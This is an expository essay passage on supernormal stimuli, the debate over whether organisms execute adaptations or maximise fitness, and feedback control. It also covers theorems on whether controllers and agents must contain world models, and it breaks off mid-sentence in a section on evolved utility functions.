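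Tinbergen later offered oystercatchers a choice between an egg of their normal size, one the size of a herring gull's egg, and one twice as long as the gull's. The birds mostly chose the largest, which no oystercatcher could have laid. They also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three. Ethologists call such stimuli supernormal because they draw a stronger response than the natural ones.

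The oystercatchers are better evidence than the goose, because a real egg was available and they did not choose it. A plausible explanation is that, within the natural range of sizes, larger eggs were better to sit on. No ancestor encountered a giant egg, so selection never set an upper limit on the preference.

Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported in *Beetles on the Bottle* that male Australian jewel beetles, of the species then called *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, try to mate with beer bottles in the wild. They found a male clinging to a brown 370-millilitre bottle by a roadside in Western Australia, then found males on two of three other bottles nearby. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), they next set out four bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and six males mounted the bottles in total. None left until the researchers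 removed them, and one stayed on while ants bit his genitals.

Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the bottles' colour and reflections together set off the males' mating behaviour. Female jewel beetles are large, golden brown and covered in small dimples. The bottles were also golden brown, and rows of little bumps near the base reflected light in a similar way. Beer was not the attraction, because the bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the mouth.

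This remained a suggestion because there were only four bottles, and none had the colour without the bumps or the bumps without the colour. Crew's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* reports that males ignored bottles of other shades, which points to colour. Rentz gave the same answer in an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*. He also recalled seeing ants drag beetles off the bottles, and the remains of many beetles on the ground around the more attractive bottles.

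Gwynne offered an evolutionary reason for the mistake in the same interview. Sperm takes little energy to produce, so a male loses less than a female from an occasional mating error. When females were the only large, brown, dimpled objects in the landscape, a rule that made males mount too readily may well have been the best one available. This explains why the rule persisted under selection, but the losses from following it were no longer small once males encountered bottles. A male tracking his success would presumably have given up on the bottles after a while, but these males did not.

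KUNC also reports that brewers later smoothed their bottles, which saved the beetles, but it cites no source for this or for its claim that the bottles had measurably reduced the beetle population.

The cue is known more precisely in mayflies, which have to lay their eggs in water. Light reflected from water is horizontally polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly horizontally, and mayflies use this polarisation to find water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, reported that dry asphalt attracts swarms of mayflies, which mate above it and lay their eggs on it. The eggs laid there all die. The researchers measured the light reflected from such a road and let mayflies in the field choose between test surfaces. The darker and smoother the asphalt, the more strongly it polarised light and the more mayflies it attracted.

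Horváth and Varjú (2004), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Eggs on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, reject two earlier explanations. One was that the insects use roads as markers for their swarms, but mayflies never lay eggs on their swarm markers. The other was that a wet road shines like water, but they also lay on completely dry roads. The remaining explanation is that the road polarises light as water does. The mayflies respond to this cue even though the road provides nothing their eggs need.

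Human cases are more instructive than those of beetles and mayflies because people can know the relevant facts, whereas the insects might simply be badly informed. Tooby and Cosmides discuss Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements that used to raise unrelated children together in small groups. They accept the anthropologist Edward Westermarck's hypothesis that close contact in the first years of life dampens later sexual interest. Among hunter-gatherers, the children one grew up with were often siblings, so the mechanism would have prevented inbreeding. In a kibbutz, unrelated children who would have been suitable partners had the same early contact. They grew up with little sexual interest in each other, although everyone knew they were not related.

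If the observation is right, it fits the executer thesis closely, because the behaviour follows the cue even though the people are unrelated. But it is disputed. In 2009 Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed people who had grown up this way, and many recalled being attracted to members of their group. The low number of marriages between them may also have had social causes.

Mismatch can occur outside modern cities. Symons cites a study of the Efe, hunter-gatherers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, among whom about half the men and a third of the women smoked recently introduced tobacco and cannabis. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, for a supply that lasted 12 hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to obtain wives. Symons argued that a researcher who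 expects behaviour to be adaptive has to find a hidden benefit in the smoking. A researcher who expects organisms to execute adaptations can use it to study which brain mechanisms the drugs act on.

### The dispute over counting children

Many anthropologists who apply evolutionary theory to people thought this view left out something important. Human behavioural ecologists, who study how people adjust their behaviour to local conditions, had found that these adjustments often correlate with reproductive success.

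William Irons reported in 1979 that among the Yomut Turkmen of Iran, the wealthier half had more surviving children than the poorer half. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder found that Kipsigis men in Kenya who owned more land had more wives and more children. Paul Turke and Laura Betzig found a similar advantage for high-ranking men on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll. In the best-known study, which Napoleon Chagnon published in 1988, Yanomamö men who had killed someone had about three times as many children on average as men who had not. Killers tended to be older, which explains part of the gap, but they also had more children than other men in the same age groups.

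Turke argued in 1990 that such findings are evidence about the mind. People have produced new social conditions for as long as they have had culture, and he thought that consciousness evolved to deal with this novelty by letting people imagine the results of different actions. If so, human behaviour need not fail in a changed environment the way a beetle's does when it meets a bottle. He read Chagnon's result as evidence that Yanomamö men strive for a reputation for fierceness as a conditional response to their circumstances.

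Symons replied that counting offspring does not reveal design. People who step out of the way of a truck surely leave more children than people who don't, but comparing the two groups would not show how vision or motor control works. It would also be pointless to compare the fertility of people whose eyes focus light on, behind or in front of the retina, because the structure of the lens shows what it is for and birth statistics could not overturn that.

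Offspring counts can even lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a trait is an adaptation. If fever helps the body fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may still have the fewest children because they are the sickest. Conversely, people with a trait may have more children because a third factor raises both the trait and fertility, or because the trait now helps reproduction through an effect it did not evolve for. Such counts also often omit the dead, which matters in a study of killers because violent men may die before anyone can interview them.

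Symons applied the same standard to Chagnon's study, which counted killings, not reputations. If Chagnon had found no correlation, he would hardly have concluded that people lack the ability to copy successful strategies. Either result would have been compatible with the psychological hypothesis, so the study did not test it. Symons made the same objection to a study by John and Stamati Crook of Tibetan polyandry, in which one woman marries several men, often brothers. The Crooks listed the conditions under which such marriages are advantageous, including inherited estates, monasteries, landlords and taxes. None of these has existed long enough to shape a complex adaptation.

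Symons is right about design, but the studies can still be useful. Tooby and Cosmides welcome them as natural experiments that show how the same human mechanisms respond to different inputs. If wealth correlates with reproduction among both Turkmen herders and Kenyan farmers, then a desire for wealth would have been a workable proxy for reproduction in many societies, which narrows the search for the mechanism a little. The two sides were also closer than their tone suggested. Irons had written that evolution produced a conscious striving for intermediate goals, such as a good diet or sexual satisfaction, and an organism that executes adaptations could have these same goals.

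Population growth does not settle the matter either. The human population grew from about five million to five billion in the ten thousand years before 1990, so people as a whole must have reproduced successfully. But with generations of 25 years, this thousandfold increase averages only 1.7% per generation. Tooby and Cosmides attribute most or all of it to better food production and public health. A few mechanisms working very well could have produced that growth even if most of the others no longer had their former effects.

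Both accounts predict the correlations between wealth and number of children in traditional societies, so these correlations can't be used to choose between them. Where owning land leads to having more children, a maximiser would seek land, and so would an executer that simply wants it. Distinguishing the accounts requires evidence from places where wealthier people no longer have more children.

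### What low fertility shows

In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining argued that people of high status in modern industrial societies do not have more children than others, and often have fewer, although they could afford more. He called this "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology". One exception is Sweden, where Martin Fieder and Susanne Huber found in 2007 that men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because fewer of them were childless. But even these men have far fewer children than they could.

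The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged more than ten children per family for years, which shows how many children people can have. Tooby and Cosmides remark that the Hutterites' neighbours have not imitated them, although the steps involved are few and simple. Symons makes the same point about ordinary couples. Everyone knows of people with average means and very large families, but few choose to follow their example. These couples know how to have more children and decide against it, whereas a beetle on a bottle may be misinformed.

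One could still argue that people maximise their number of descendants, because small families might be a long-term investment. Parents with fewer children can give each of them more. If these children then do better and have more children of their own, the parents could end up with more descendants than a couple who had a larger family.

In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson studied family size using records of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. Children from smaller families did better socially and economically, and the advantage lasted across four generations. It was greatest when the original family was well off. But the advantage did not lead to more descendants. People who had more children also had more descendants in later generations.

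That finding is strong evidence against the investment defence, at least for twentieth-century Sweden, where nearly all children survived in large and small families alike. Where many children die young, having fewer and feeding them better might leave parents with more descendants. The study was also observational, so families of different sizes may have differed in other ways, but those differences would have to be large to hide a reproductive benefit of small families. The results are consistent with people wanting their children to do well in life, a goal that was probably once associated with having many descendants but no longer was in Sweden.

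Fertility is now low in much of the world. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the global average at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, the level at which a population with low mortality replaces itself. South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75.

People in rich countries have fewer children than they have the means to raise, which counts against the view that people maximise fitness. Replacement level is the wrong standard for judging this, because a population can shrink under terrible conditions even when all its members are doing as well as possible, and it can grow even when they have half as many children as they could.

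Some of the shortfall is involuntary. People fail to find a partner, run into infertility or can't afford a larger home, and surveys regularly find that they have fewer children than they would like. But the number they give is usually between two and three, far below ten. Nobody trying to maximise fitness would choose so few in a country where nearly every child survives.

So the evidence rules out a general human aim of having as many descendants as possible, and makes any hidden mechanism that reliably produces that result very unlikely. It does not identify the mechanisms that people have instead. Because of contraception, a desire for sex may no longer lead to children by itself. Or people may be competing for status, which has become expensive to pass on to a child.

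Turke suggested a third possibility, and Patricia Draper made a similar proposal. A prosperous woman who lives far from her relatives may feel poorer than a poor woman in an extended family, because the mechanism that assesses her resources responds to the number of kin around her rather than to money in a bank. Tooby and Cosmides called this hypothesis promising, although it came from the other side of the dispute. Researchers can test it by comparing women who have the same income but different numbers of relatives nearby.

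Selection on people can continue even when fertility is low. With contraception, the number of children people have depends more on how much they want them. If differences in this desire are partly heritable, as twin studies suggest, the genetic variants that lead to larger families will become more common. A stronger desire for children could spread in this way, and the people who had it would still be acting on that desire, not on a wish to spread their alleles.

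## Feedback control, and whether a controller needs a model

An organism that only executes adaptations does not work out the consequences of its actions, but it can still reach some goals very reliably. The theory of feedback control, which engineers developed for steam engines, ships and heating systems, explains how. A controller senses a variable, compares it with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference. It can do this without representing why the action works.

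### A thermostat

Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on at 20 °C and off at 21 °C, and it is 10 °C outside. In older thermostats the sensor is a strip of two metals joined face to face. The metals expand by different amounts when they warm up, so the strip bends as the temperature changes.

1. The room loses heat through the walls and cools to 20 °C.
2. The strip bends far enough to close an electrical contact, which starts the boiler.
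3. The radiators warm the room, and the strip gradually bends back.
4. At 21 °C the contact opens and the boiler stops, so the room begins to cool again.

If someone opens a window, the room cools faster and the boiler runs more. If the sun shines in, the boiler runs less. The thermostat has no sensor for windows or sunshine and does not need one, because it responds to the temperature they affect.

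The electrician who installed the thermostat had to know that the boiler heats the room. If the wires led to an air conditioner instead, the thermostat would still close its contact at 20 °C and keep it closed as the room got colder.

### Proportional control

A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. A proportional controller adjusts its output to the size of the error, which makes it easier to analyse. Let p be the temperature, r the reference value and o the controller's output. Then

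o = c(r − p)

dp/dt = k·o + d

The first equation describes the controller and the second describes the room. The gain, c, sets how strongly, and in which direction, the controller responds to an error. k is how fast one unit of output warms the room, and d is the combined effect of everything else on the temperature, such as draughts and sunshine. Neither k nor d appears in the controller's equation.

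Let E = r − p be the error. If r and d are constant, the two equations combine into dE/dt = −ck·E − d. If the error starts at E₀, the solution is

E(t) = −d/(ck) + (E₀ + d/(ck)) · exp(−ckt)

The second term shrinks to about 37% of its size in every period of length 1/(ck), which engineers call the time constant. This leaves a lasting error of size d/(ck).

Suppose ck is 0.5 per minute and the room loses 0.1 °C per minute, so that d = −0.1. The time constant is two minutes. If the room starts at the reference temperature, it is 0.13 °C too cold after two minutes and settles at 0.2 °C too cold. An error of 0.2 °C produces 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 °C of heating per minute, which exactly replaces the loss. Without the controller, a room that kept losing heat at this rate would be 6 °C colder after an hour.

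A proportional controller produces no heat without an error, so some error has to remain. James Watt's governor for steam engines has the same limitation. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down they drop and open it. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that the speed settles at a lower value when the engine has more work to do, although writers often describe the governor as keeping it constant. If the speed never changed, the arms would never move and the valve could not let in more steam. Weinberger thinks it is more illuminating to describe the governor as matching the supply of steam to the workload. Similarly, body temperature and blood pressure vary with the body's needs, although textbooks often present them as fixed.

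A higher gain reduces the lasting error. With ck at 5 per minute instead of 0.5, the room would settle only 0.02 °C below the reference. But if the sensor responds late, the controller keeps heating after the room is warm enough, then keeps cooling after it is cool enough. The temperature swings grow if the delay exceeds π/(2ck), which is about three minutes at the lower gain but only 19 seconds at the higher one.

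The sign of the gain matters even more than its size. If someone reverses the wiring, so that ck is −0.5, the controller cools a room that is already too cold. The same heat loss then produces an error of 0.2 × (exp(0.5t) − 1), which is 2.2 °C after five minutes and would be 29 °C after ten if the equipment could cool that hard. The reversed controller senses the same variable and compares it with the same reference as the working one, and differs only in the sign of its gain. Nothing in either controller indicates which sign is right. An engineer chooses the sign for a heating system, whereas in organisms selection has favoured variants with a workable sign.

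### Removing the lasting error

A controller can remove the lasting error if its output also depends on the error's past. An integral term adds up the error over time:

o = c(r − p) + b∫(r − p)dt

As long as the room is too cold, the integral grows and the heating increases. The output can settle only when the integral stops changing, which happens only when the error is zero. The integral then keeps the heating at the level needed to replace the lost heat, even with no error.

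In the example, let bk be 0.0625 per minute squared. The error now follows 0.1t · exp(−t/4). It peaks at 0.15 °C after four minutes and is below 0.02 °C after twenty. If the heat loss changes, the room temperature changes briefly and then returns to the reference. The controller still has no sensor for heat loss and would still fail if its gains had the wrong sign.

### How a bacterium adapts exactly

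The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has an integral controller made of proteins. It swims by rotating several long filaments. When their motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward for about a second. When some of the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles briefly, then sets off in a new, largely random direction.

The cell finds food by changing how often it tumbles. While the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate is rising, the cell tumbles less, so it swims for longer in directions that lead to more of it. This behaviour, called chemotaxis, does not require information about where the source is.

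Receptors on the cell's surface regulate an enzyme, CheA, whose activity makes the cell tumble. Aspartate lowers this activity. When experimenters add aspartate to a well-mixed solution, the cells tumble less at first but return within minutes to almost exactly their earlier rate, although the aspartate is still there. This return is called exact adaptation. Without it, a cell surrounded by aspartate would hardly tumble at all and could not respond to a further rise in aspartate.

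It depends on small chemical tags, methyl groups, that make the receptors more active. One enzyme, CheR, adds them and another, CheB, removes them. One might expect that the return could be exact only if the cell contained precisely the right amounts of both. In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model in which this precision is unnecessary. They assumed that CheR adds methyl groups at a rate that doesn't depend on receptor activity, while CheB removes them only from active receptors. In simplified form, if m is the number of methyl groups and A is the activity,

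dm/dt = R − B·A

where R and B are rates that depend on the amounts of the two enzymes. The number of methyl groups stops changing only when A = R/B. The aspartate concentration does not appear in this expression, so activity returns to the same value at any steady concentration, as long as the receptors can still take on or lose methyl groups.

The equation also shows why this is integral control. The methyl groups accumulate the difference between the activity and its reference value, as the heating controller accumulates the temperature error. The reference value is the ratio of the two rates, and no separate part of the cell stores it.

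The model predicts that changing the amount of CheR will change how often the cells normally tumble and how long they take to adapt, but that they will still return to the tumbling rate they had before the stimulus. In 1999 Uri Alon, Michael Surette, Barkai and Leibler tested this by varying the amount of CheR from about half to about fifty times its normal level. The normal tumbling rate and the adaptation time changed considerably, but the return remained accurate throughout the range. This is strong evidence that accurate return does not depend on finely adjusted protein levels. However, the cells recover less completely from large doses of another attractant, serine.

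In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi, Yun Huang, Melvin Simon and John Doyle showed that the Barkai–Leibler model uses integral feedback. They also argued that any system that adapts exactly despite changes in its parameters must contain some form of integral feedback. This gives biologists a reason to look for an integrator wherever they find such adaptation.

The bacterium's goal is still a proxy, because its receptors respond to a chemical rather than to the chemical's value as food. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use, such as fucose, which resembles the sugar galactose. Mutants that could no longer use galactose also kept swimming towards it.

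### Correlation and models

Many people find it hard to believe that a controller can work this well without a model of its surroundings. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, said that biologists always describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and using it to make decisions. But the models they actually use to study the bacterium are simple dynamical systems, much like the equations above.

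Whether the description is right depends on what counts as a model. In model-based control engineering, a model is a structure inside a system whose parts relate to one another as the corresponding properties of the outside world do. The Smith predictor, which Otto Smith proposed in 1957 for processes with long delays, contains one. For a shower at the end of a long pipe, the controller would include a simulated valve, pipe and water temperature. Opening the simulated valve raises the simulated temperature, as it would in the real shower, so the controller can adjust the real valve before the hot water arrives.

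A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without containing a model of the room. The curve of its metal strip tracks the temperature, but a thermometer can contain an identical strip and control nothing. The thermostat is a controller because it turns the heating on below 20 °C and off above 21 °C. This rule does not correspond to anything in the room.

A controller has to be correlated with what it controls in order to work, but calling that correlation a model does not explain how the controller works. If we defined a model more broadly, as anything that carries information about its surroundings, a thermostat would have one, since reading its strip reduces our uncertainty about the room. But a stone warmed by the sun would also have a model of the weather, even though it controls nothing.

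Others say that a controller has an implicit model because its design presupposes certain facts. The heating controller's positive gain, for example, presupposes that more output makes the room warmer. Listing such presuppositions can help when looking for a fault. However, they are conditions under which the controller works, just as a key works only in a lock of the right shape. The presupposition about heating is just the sign of c, so someone who already knows the sign learns nothing more about the controller from being told that it has an implicit model.

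It is harder to say whether integral control uses a model. In the heated room, the integral term settles at a value proportional to the heat loss, although no sensor measures that loss. Control theorists following Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham (1976) describe an integrator as an internal model of a constant disturbance. The description is more natural when the disturbance is a steady oscillation. To cancel the oscillation completely and robustly, a feedback system needs a component that can oscillate at the same frequency, and this component's behaviour matches that of the disturbance. An integrator is at best a minimal model, a single number that stays constant when the disturbance does. The same is true of the bacterium's methyl groups. The thermostat and the proportional controller have no internal model even in this minimal sense.

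### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that controllers need models is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, counts more than 1,700 citations of the article and notes that people disagree about whether it shows what its title claims.

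The theorem concerns a regulator that responds to events in a system. The event and the response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when the outcomes are more predictable and zero when the outcome is always the same. An optimal regulator makes this entropy as low as possible.

Suppose the system produces 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the regulator also chooses 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is the remainder when their sum is divided by 3. A regulator that chooses 0 when the system produces 0, 2 when it produces 1, and 1 when it produces 2 always makes the outcome 0, so the outcome's entropy is zero and the regulator is optimal.

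The proof first shows that all of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcomes more predictable by choosing the response with the more common outcome more often, so it would not be optimal. Conant and Ashby then observe that a regulator doesn't need several responses with the same outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator uses only one for each event. Its response is therefore a function of the event, which is what they mean by calling it a model of the system.

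Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators can be equally successful without being models in this sense, but call them unnecessarily complex. So their theorem does not cover every good regulator.

The larger problem is that a function need not contain anything most people would call a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator would qualify even if it copied its input or did the same thing whatever happened. He also notes that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system, so it never has to infer the system's state from indirect evidence, which is the main purpose of a model.

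The theorem's measure of success is also odd, because it depends only on how constant the outcome is, not on whether the outcome is wanted. In the example, a regulator that responds to 0 with 1, to 1 with 0, and to 2 with 2 always produces the outcome 1, and is equally good by this measure. A heating system that held every room at exactly 40 °C would be perfect by the same measure.

Conant and Ashby discussed controllers that respond to errors, and called them "primitive and demonstrably inferior". Their example is a cow in a stream of icy air. A centre in the brain generates more heat if the blood cools, but nerves in the skin detect the cold first, so the cow's body warms the blood before it cools. They are right that a controller that waits for an error cannot prevent every error. Even with integral control, the room in the example cools by 0.15 °C before it recovers. But organisms can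 survive many small errors, and a proof that the best possible regulator has some property does not show that an adequate one has it.

Wentworth looked for conditions under which a regulator would need a model, and found four that are jointly sufficient. First, the regulator makes optimal decisions. Second, it receives some information early and has to store it until it acts. Third, it stores as little information as possible. Fourth, it can face many different tasks, and learns which one only from later information. The tasks must be varied enough that any difference in what the early information implied about the world matters for at least one of them. For example, an animal might explore a valley in the morning and find out only in the afternoon whether it needs water, food or a hiding place. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores has to be equivalent to the probabilities that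 a perfect reasoner would assign to the possible states of the world. A thermostat doesn't meet the second or fourth condition, because it acts on the present temperature and has only one task.

### Ascribing beliefs to a regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers every good regulator, using a different definition of a model. In their theory, a regulator has a model if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment.

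A regulator and its environment can be treated as two connected machines whose states change step by step according to fixed rules. An observer chooses a "good set" of combinations of states that count as success. The regulator is good if the good set contains a non-empty group of combinations that the two machines never leave once they are in it. When the regulator is in a given state, the observer ascribes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany that state within this group.

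In a simplified example, a room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room reaches 19 °C and off when it reaches 22 °C. Once the cycle is under way, the heating can be on at 19, 20 or 21 °C, and off at 22, 21 or 20 °C. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 21 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 22 °C.

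Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently. When the regulator acts and receives a new input, the belief ascribed to its next state includes every possibility that a person reasoning from the old belief would still have to consider. It may include more, because the definition allows the regulator to forget. The converse is also true. If an observer can interpret a system in this way, with an accurate model of the environment and beliefs that imply success, the system is a good regulator.

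The proof is sound, but it does not show that regulators contain models in the engineers' sense. The thermostat's switch has two positions and no list of temperatures, and the observer inferred the beliefs from the behaviour of the whole system. As Virgo and colleagues say, the model belongs as much to the observer as to the regulator. Their example is a doorstop, which has a single state and holds the door without doing anything. Under their theorem, an observer can ascribe a model to it, but the ascribed belief never changes. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose ascribed beliefs change with every clue. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must start by building a model.

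### When reaching many goals requires a model

A thermostat has one goal, so it needs only one rule. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system that can reach a wide enough range of goals must encode a model that predicts its environment.

The environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

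The proof shows how to extract the probabilities by watching what the agent chooses. It resembles finding out what someone knows about a biased coin by offering bets. If the person always takes the better side of a bet on whether 100 tosses will produce more than k heads, one can raise k until the person changes sides. A change near 70 indicates that the coin lands heads about 70% of the time. Richens and colleagues similarly give the agent a choice between two goals. To reach one, a certain action must have a certain result at most k times in a series of attempts, and to reach the other, it must have that result more than k times. The point at which the agent switches goals gives an estimate of the probability P, with an error of at most

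√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the error is at most 0.075. This bound falls to 0.024 when n is 1,000, so an agent that succeeds at longer tasks must encode more accurate probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

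A second theorem in the same article shows that an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action can be optimal without encoding the probabilities, and that nobody could recover them from its behaviour. The original proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires a narrower range of goals. For agents that choose at random, its proof needs δ to be below one half, and the estimates are less accurate.

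This is a much stronger argument for models than Conant and Ashby's, because the extracted probabilities predict what the environment will do. However, Richens and colleagues make clear that they have proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, a huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem. But the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth, so such a table would not fit in an animal's brain. An animal that could handle so many goals would presumably need something more like a model. The theorem does not cover a thermostat, or a bacterium that can only swim towards or away from certain chemicals.

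### The test for the controlled variable

One has to find out by experiment what an organism controls in a particular behaviour, and how. The engineer and psychologist William Powers proposed the test for the controlled variable in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). The experimenter guesses which quantity the organism controls, disturbs it, and calculates how much the quantity would change if nothing opposed the disturbance. If the quantity changes about that much, the guess was wrong. If it changes much less, the experimenter checks whether the organism's own actions cancel the disturbance, and whether they stop doing so when the organism can no longer sense the quantity.

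A candle beside the thermostat shows why this is useful. Suppose it keeps the thermostat 5 °C warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat still switches at 20 and 21 °C, so the room cools to between 15 and 16 °C. The candle changes the room's temperature but not the thermostat's, so the controlled variable is the temperature at the sensor. The two temperatures are normally so close that nobody could tell which one is controlled just by watching.

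The last two checks matter because some things resist disturbance without controlling anything. Weinberger describes a bath with the tap running and the drain open. If someone turns up the tap, the water rises and the greater pressure pushes more water through the drain. The level settles again, even though the bath has no sensor or reference value.

Disturbances can also help show whether an organism relies on a model. A baseball fielder running to catch a high ball might predict where it will land and go there. Or the fielder might run so that the ball's image keeps rising at a steady rate (more exactly, so that the tangent of its angle above the horizon does). If the image speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. Correcting these errors brings the fielder to the right place without any prediction. Both methods produce successful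 catches and similar paths, so you can't tell them apart by watching ordinary games. In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had people catch virtual balls and changed the balls' vertical motion in mid-flight. The fielders' movements fitted the steady-rise method but not prediction of the landing point. People can predict where things will fall in other situations, but they don't seem to rely on prediction here.

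The same test can distinguish control of the number of eggs in a nest from control of the number of offspring. In 1887 the naturalist Charles Phillips reported that he had taken eggs from the nest of a flicker, a North American woodpecker, always leaving one behind. She laid 71 eggs in 73 days, many times a normal clutch. Her laying opposed the loss of eggs, although almost none of the replacements could become offspring. Farmers have long done the opposite with hens by adding china eggs to the nest. A broody hen will stop laying and sit on them, though they will never hatch.

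## Organisms that learn and plan, and why their goals are not fitness

A broody hen sitting on china eggs is clearly executing an adaptation. A hungry person who goes to the fridge for cheese is a harder case, because people don't inherit a mechanism for opening fridges. The person thinks of ways to get food, compares their likely results and picks one. This makes the person an optimiser in a stronger sense than natural selection, which cannot compare alternatives in advance.

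Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* uses the example of a hungry person and a fridge to show what selection and planning each contribute. Selection produced the hunger, and the person worked out how to satisfy it. This fits the thesis that organisms execute adaptations, because the ability to plan is itself an inherited mechanism, and its goal comes from another inherited mechanism, hunger.

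The thesis does not explain why the goal is food, though. An animal that can plan could plan to have as many descendants as possible. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that if an animal fully understood how the world works, a desire for descendants alone would do strictly better than desires that also included eating and sex. So the explanation must lie in something that animals don't know or can't do.

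### Why animals have goals at all

Another question is why selection gave animals goals at all, when it might have built in the right behaviour for every situation. Economists discuss this as a question about utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the animal prefers, and the animal chooses the option with the highest expected number. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argued that such functions evolved because they let animals deal with novelty and complexity.

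Suppose an animal may have to choose between any two of 100 foods. A list of the right choice for every pair would have 4,950 entries. An animal that attaches a value to each food needs only 100 values and a way of comparing them.

Values also help when the odds are new. In a 1978 experiment that Robson describes, John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor let great tits choose between two food sources with different, unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food at first to find out which source was better, and came within 5% of the best possible total. Selection could not have built in knowledge of which source was better, because the experimenters had set the odds.

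Robson proved a related result in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001). Suppose an animal values each rate of food intake by the average number of offspring it makes possible. Given enough repetitions, a simple rule of thumb then leads the animal to the best option whatever the odds, without any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, an animal following any rule that always succeeds in this way must choose as if it had that utility function. The animal doesn't need to represent offspring, as long as its pleasure in eating rises and falls with intake in the right way.

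### Feedback that comes too late and too rarely

An animal could instead try different options and see how many offspring each one produces. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, show with a small example why this works badly. Option A leads to two offspring with probability 2/3 and to one with probability 1/3. Option B has the probabilities reversed. An animal tries each option once, then commits to the one that produced more offspring, or chooses at random if they tied. A produces more offspring with probability 4/9, and the two options tie with probability 4/9, so the animal commits to A two times in three and to B one time in three.

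An animal with an inherited preference for A never chooses B. Not counting the trial itself, it has 5/3 offspring on average, while the experimenting animal has 14/9, a difference of about 7%. With that advantage, a type that started at 1% of the population would be a majority after 67 generations.

Real animals face a much harder problem, because they make thousands of decisions between one birth and the next. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares this to running a business when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. An owner who goes bankrupt cannot tell which of a million decisions was to blame. But across many businesses, good decisions will be more common among the survivors. Selection works the same way. It is slow and wasteful, but it depends on actual reproduction. Learning within a lifetime is much faster because it relies on frequent signals,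 such as taste and pain, but these can be misleading.

Even a system that contains a definition of its final goal may need such signals. The chess computer Deep Blue usually could not search far enough ahead to reach checkmate, so it scored the positions it did reach by which pieces were left and where they stood. Robson compares these scores to utilities.

The delay in feedback explains why animals don't learn by counting offspring, but not why they don't *want* offspring above all else. An animal could have that desire and rely on inherited beliefs about how to fulfil it, for example that eating helps it survive and that surviving helps it reproduce.

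### Information that ancestors supply

Samuelson and Swinkels reply that selection can adjust desires far more easily than beliefs. If carrots raise fitness, a slightly stronger liking for them will spread, even if the path from vitamin A to healthy children is complicated. A belief with the same effect would require a brain that represented vitamins, health and the connections between them, and small mutations are unlikely to produce such a brain.

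In their model, an animal accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat. Each choice gives it some probability of success, meaning that it survives long enough to reproduce. It has an impression of each probability, and one impression may be much more reliable than the other, but it has to turn both into estimates by the same rule. Success is worth 1 to the animal, and accepting may bring an extra utility, y, which one can think of as the pleasure of eating. Fitness is highest when

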